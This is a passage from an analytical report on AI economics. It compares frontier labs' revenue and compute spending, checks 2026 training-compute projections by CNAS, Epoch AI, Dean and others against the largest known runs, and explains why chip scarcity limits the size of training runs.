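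The usual reply is that revenue is growing about as fast as spending. SiliconANGLE's figures for annualised revenue, $13 billion at OpenAI and $7 billion at Anthropic, were well out of date when it published them in April 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts it at over $40 billion by August, three times the figure a year earlier. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later and more than $47 billion by May.

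This shows that there is demand, but not that training pays for itself. OpenAI's compute spending is also on course to triple in 2026, to $50 billion, which is more than its annualised revenue in August. Anthropic is in a better position. Its compute and infrastructure cost 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to TMTPost. But its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, so its revenue has to grow as fast to maintain that position.

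A single run is affordable on such budgets. The tenfold run would take 3–7% of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute this year. The rest of the research compute strains the budget more. If final runs still take about a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, a developer that spends $8 billion on a hundredfold run would spend about $80 billion on research compute in total. OpenAI projects $121 billion of compute spending by 2028, according to SiliconANGLE, so that would leave about a third for serving users. If the run cost $17 billion, research compute would cost about $170 billion at the same ratio, which exceeds the projection.

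The growth also can't continue for long. Three more years of tripling would take OpenAI's annualised revenue from $40 billion to more than $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Investment in AI is already close to that level. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold yearly growth in compute would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Even without that, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because constant spending would still add chips that developers could use to train new models.

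*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* also discusses whether current investment can be sustained, but deliberately does not predict what would happen if it can't. Growth might slow, or some companies might fail.

### The main projections and the record for 2026

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that training compute would reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's by the late 2020s or early 2030s. It assumed that compute would keep doubling roughly every seven months until the cost reached what a large technology company could spend. It also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every eight to nine months, increasing effective compute by another factor of about 1,000, to about a million times GPT-4's. The projection did not depend on government money or a breakthrough in chip design.

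Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether fourfold yearly growth in training compute was technically feasible, given constraints on power, chip manufacturing and data, and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed that arises because some calculations must wait for others to finish. It found that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute, so both the tenfold and hundredfold increases would fit within it. The study did not settle whether anyone would want to pay for such runs.

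Dean's April 2025 forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. The forecast projects that an imaginary leading company's largest training runs will reach 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026 and 2 × 10^28 by March 2027. Dean assumed that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, that the leading company's share of it would grow 1.4-fold, and that the company would keep using about 40% of its compute for training until 2027.

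The table extends the CNAS and Epoch AI growth rates from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra's in September 2026, to compare them with what happened.

| Projection | Largest run in 2026 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, doubling every seven months | 1.3 × 10^27 | 64 |
| Epoch AI, fourfold a year | 2.7 × 10^27 | 128 |
| Dean | 4 × 10^27 | 190 |
| Largest known run (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^26 | 24 |
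| Nesov's estimate for the largest 2026 models | 1.3 × 10^27 | 62 |

CNAS's rate matches Nesov's estimate almost exactly, though this is partly luck because that estimate is so uncertain. Epoch AI's rate is too high by a factor of about two, and Dean's figure by a factor of about three. All three are too high when measured against Grok 4 instead.

Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, made a thousandfold prediction in 2023 that failed. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Suleyman (2026) expects another 1,000-fold increase by the end of 2028. This forecast is far more modest because it is for effective compute, which also counts gains from better methods. He says these gains halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which alone would give a factor of 17 from April 2026 to the end of 2028. The remaining factor of about 59 requires training compute to grow 4.5-fold a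 year, in line with the historical trend. A 59-fold increase from Grok 4 would reach 3 × 10^28 FLOP, not far above the 2 × 10^28 that Nesov projects for 2028.

His figure for 2030 is much harder to believe. He calls it plausible that the industry will then be adding 200 gigawatts of compute a year, more than McKinsey projects for total demand that year. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $7.6 trillion a year, or about 7% of the world's output.

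Nesov expects growth in training compute to slow after 2029. He projects 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2027 and 8 × 10^28 in 2029, but only 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. On that path, training compute would reach 10 times Grok 4's in 2027 and 100 times by 2029. It wouldn't reach 100 times his 2026 estimate until about 2031.

### Why more chips need not mean larger runs

Dean's forecast was about right on chip supply but wrong about the largest training run. He expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the industry had sold about 20 million. He expected the leading company to average 1 million during the year, and OpenAI went from about 400,000 to 1.7 million. If OpenAI had used its chips as he assumed, it could have done a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by early 2026.

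The most likely explanation is that he allowed too little compute for experiments. He allocated 4–6% of the leading company's compute to experiments in 2024 to 2026, and 40% to training runs. OpenAI's split in 2024 was almost the reverse. OpenAI also released several models, so no single run used all the remaining compute. In 2025 its research spending grew, while the final training run for its flagship model shrank.

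Training runs need the same chips that serve users. Bogaart and colleagues cite estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips can serve is growing only three- to fourfold. By May 2026, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year. When chips are this scarce, a developer that reserves a gigawatt site for a 100-day training run gives up the income it could have earned by renting the site out or using it to serve customers.

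Developers also prioritize the newest racks for serving large models, so Nesov expects them to do much of their pre-training on the previous generation. The run he projects for 2028 uses three gigawatts of Blackwells, although Rubin will have been available for two years by then. If he is right, the hundredfold run will cost closer to $17 billion than $8 billion, or will have to wait until Rubin chips are no longer needed to serve customers.

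Even xAI, which had relatively few users of its own, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, where xAI had trained Grok 4, and part of Colossus 2. The rent is up to $15 billion a year, about 30 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4.
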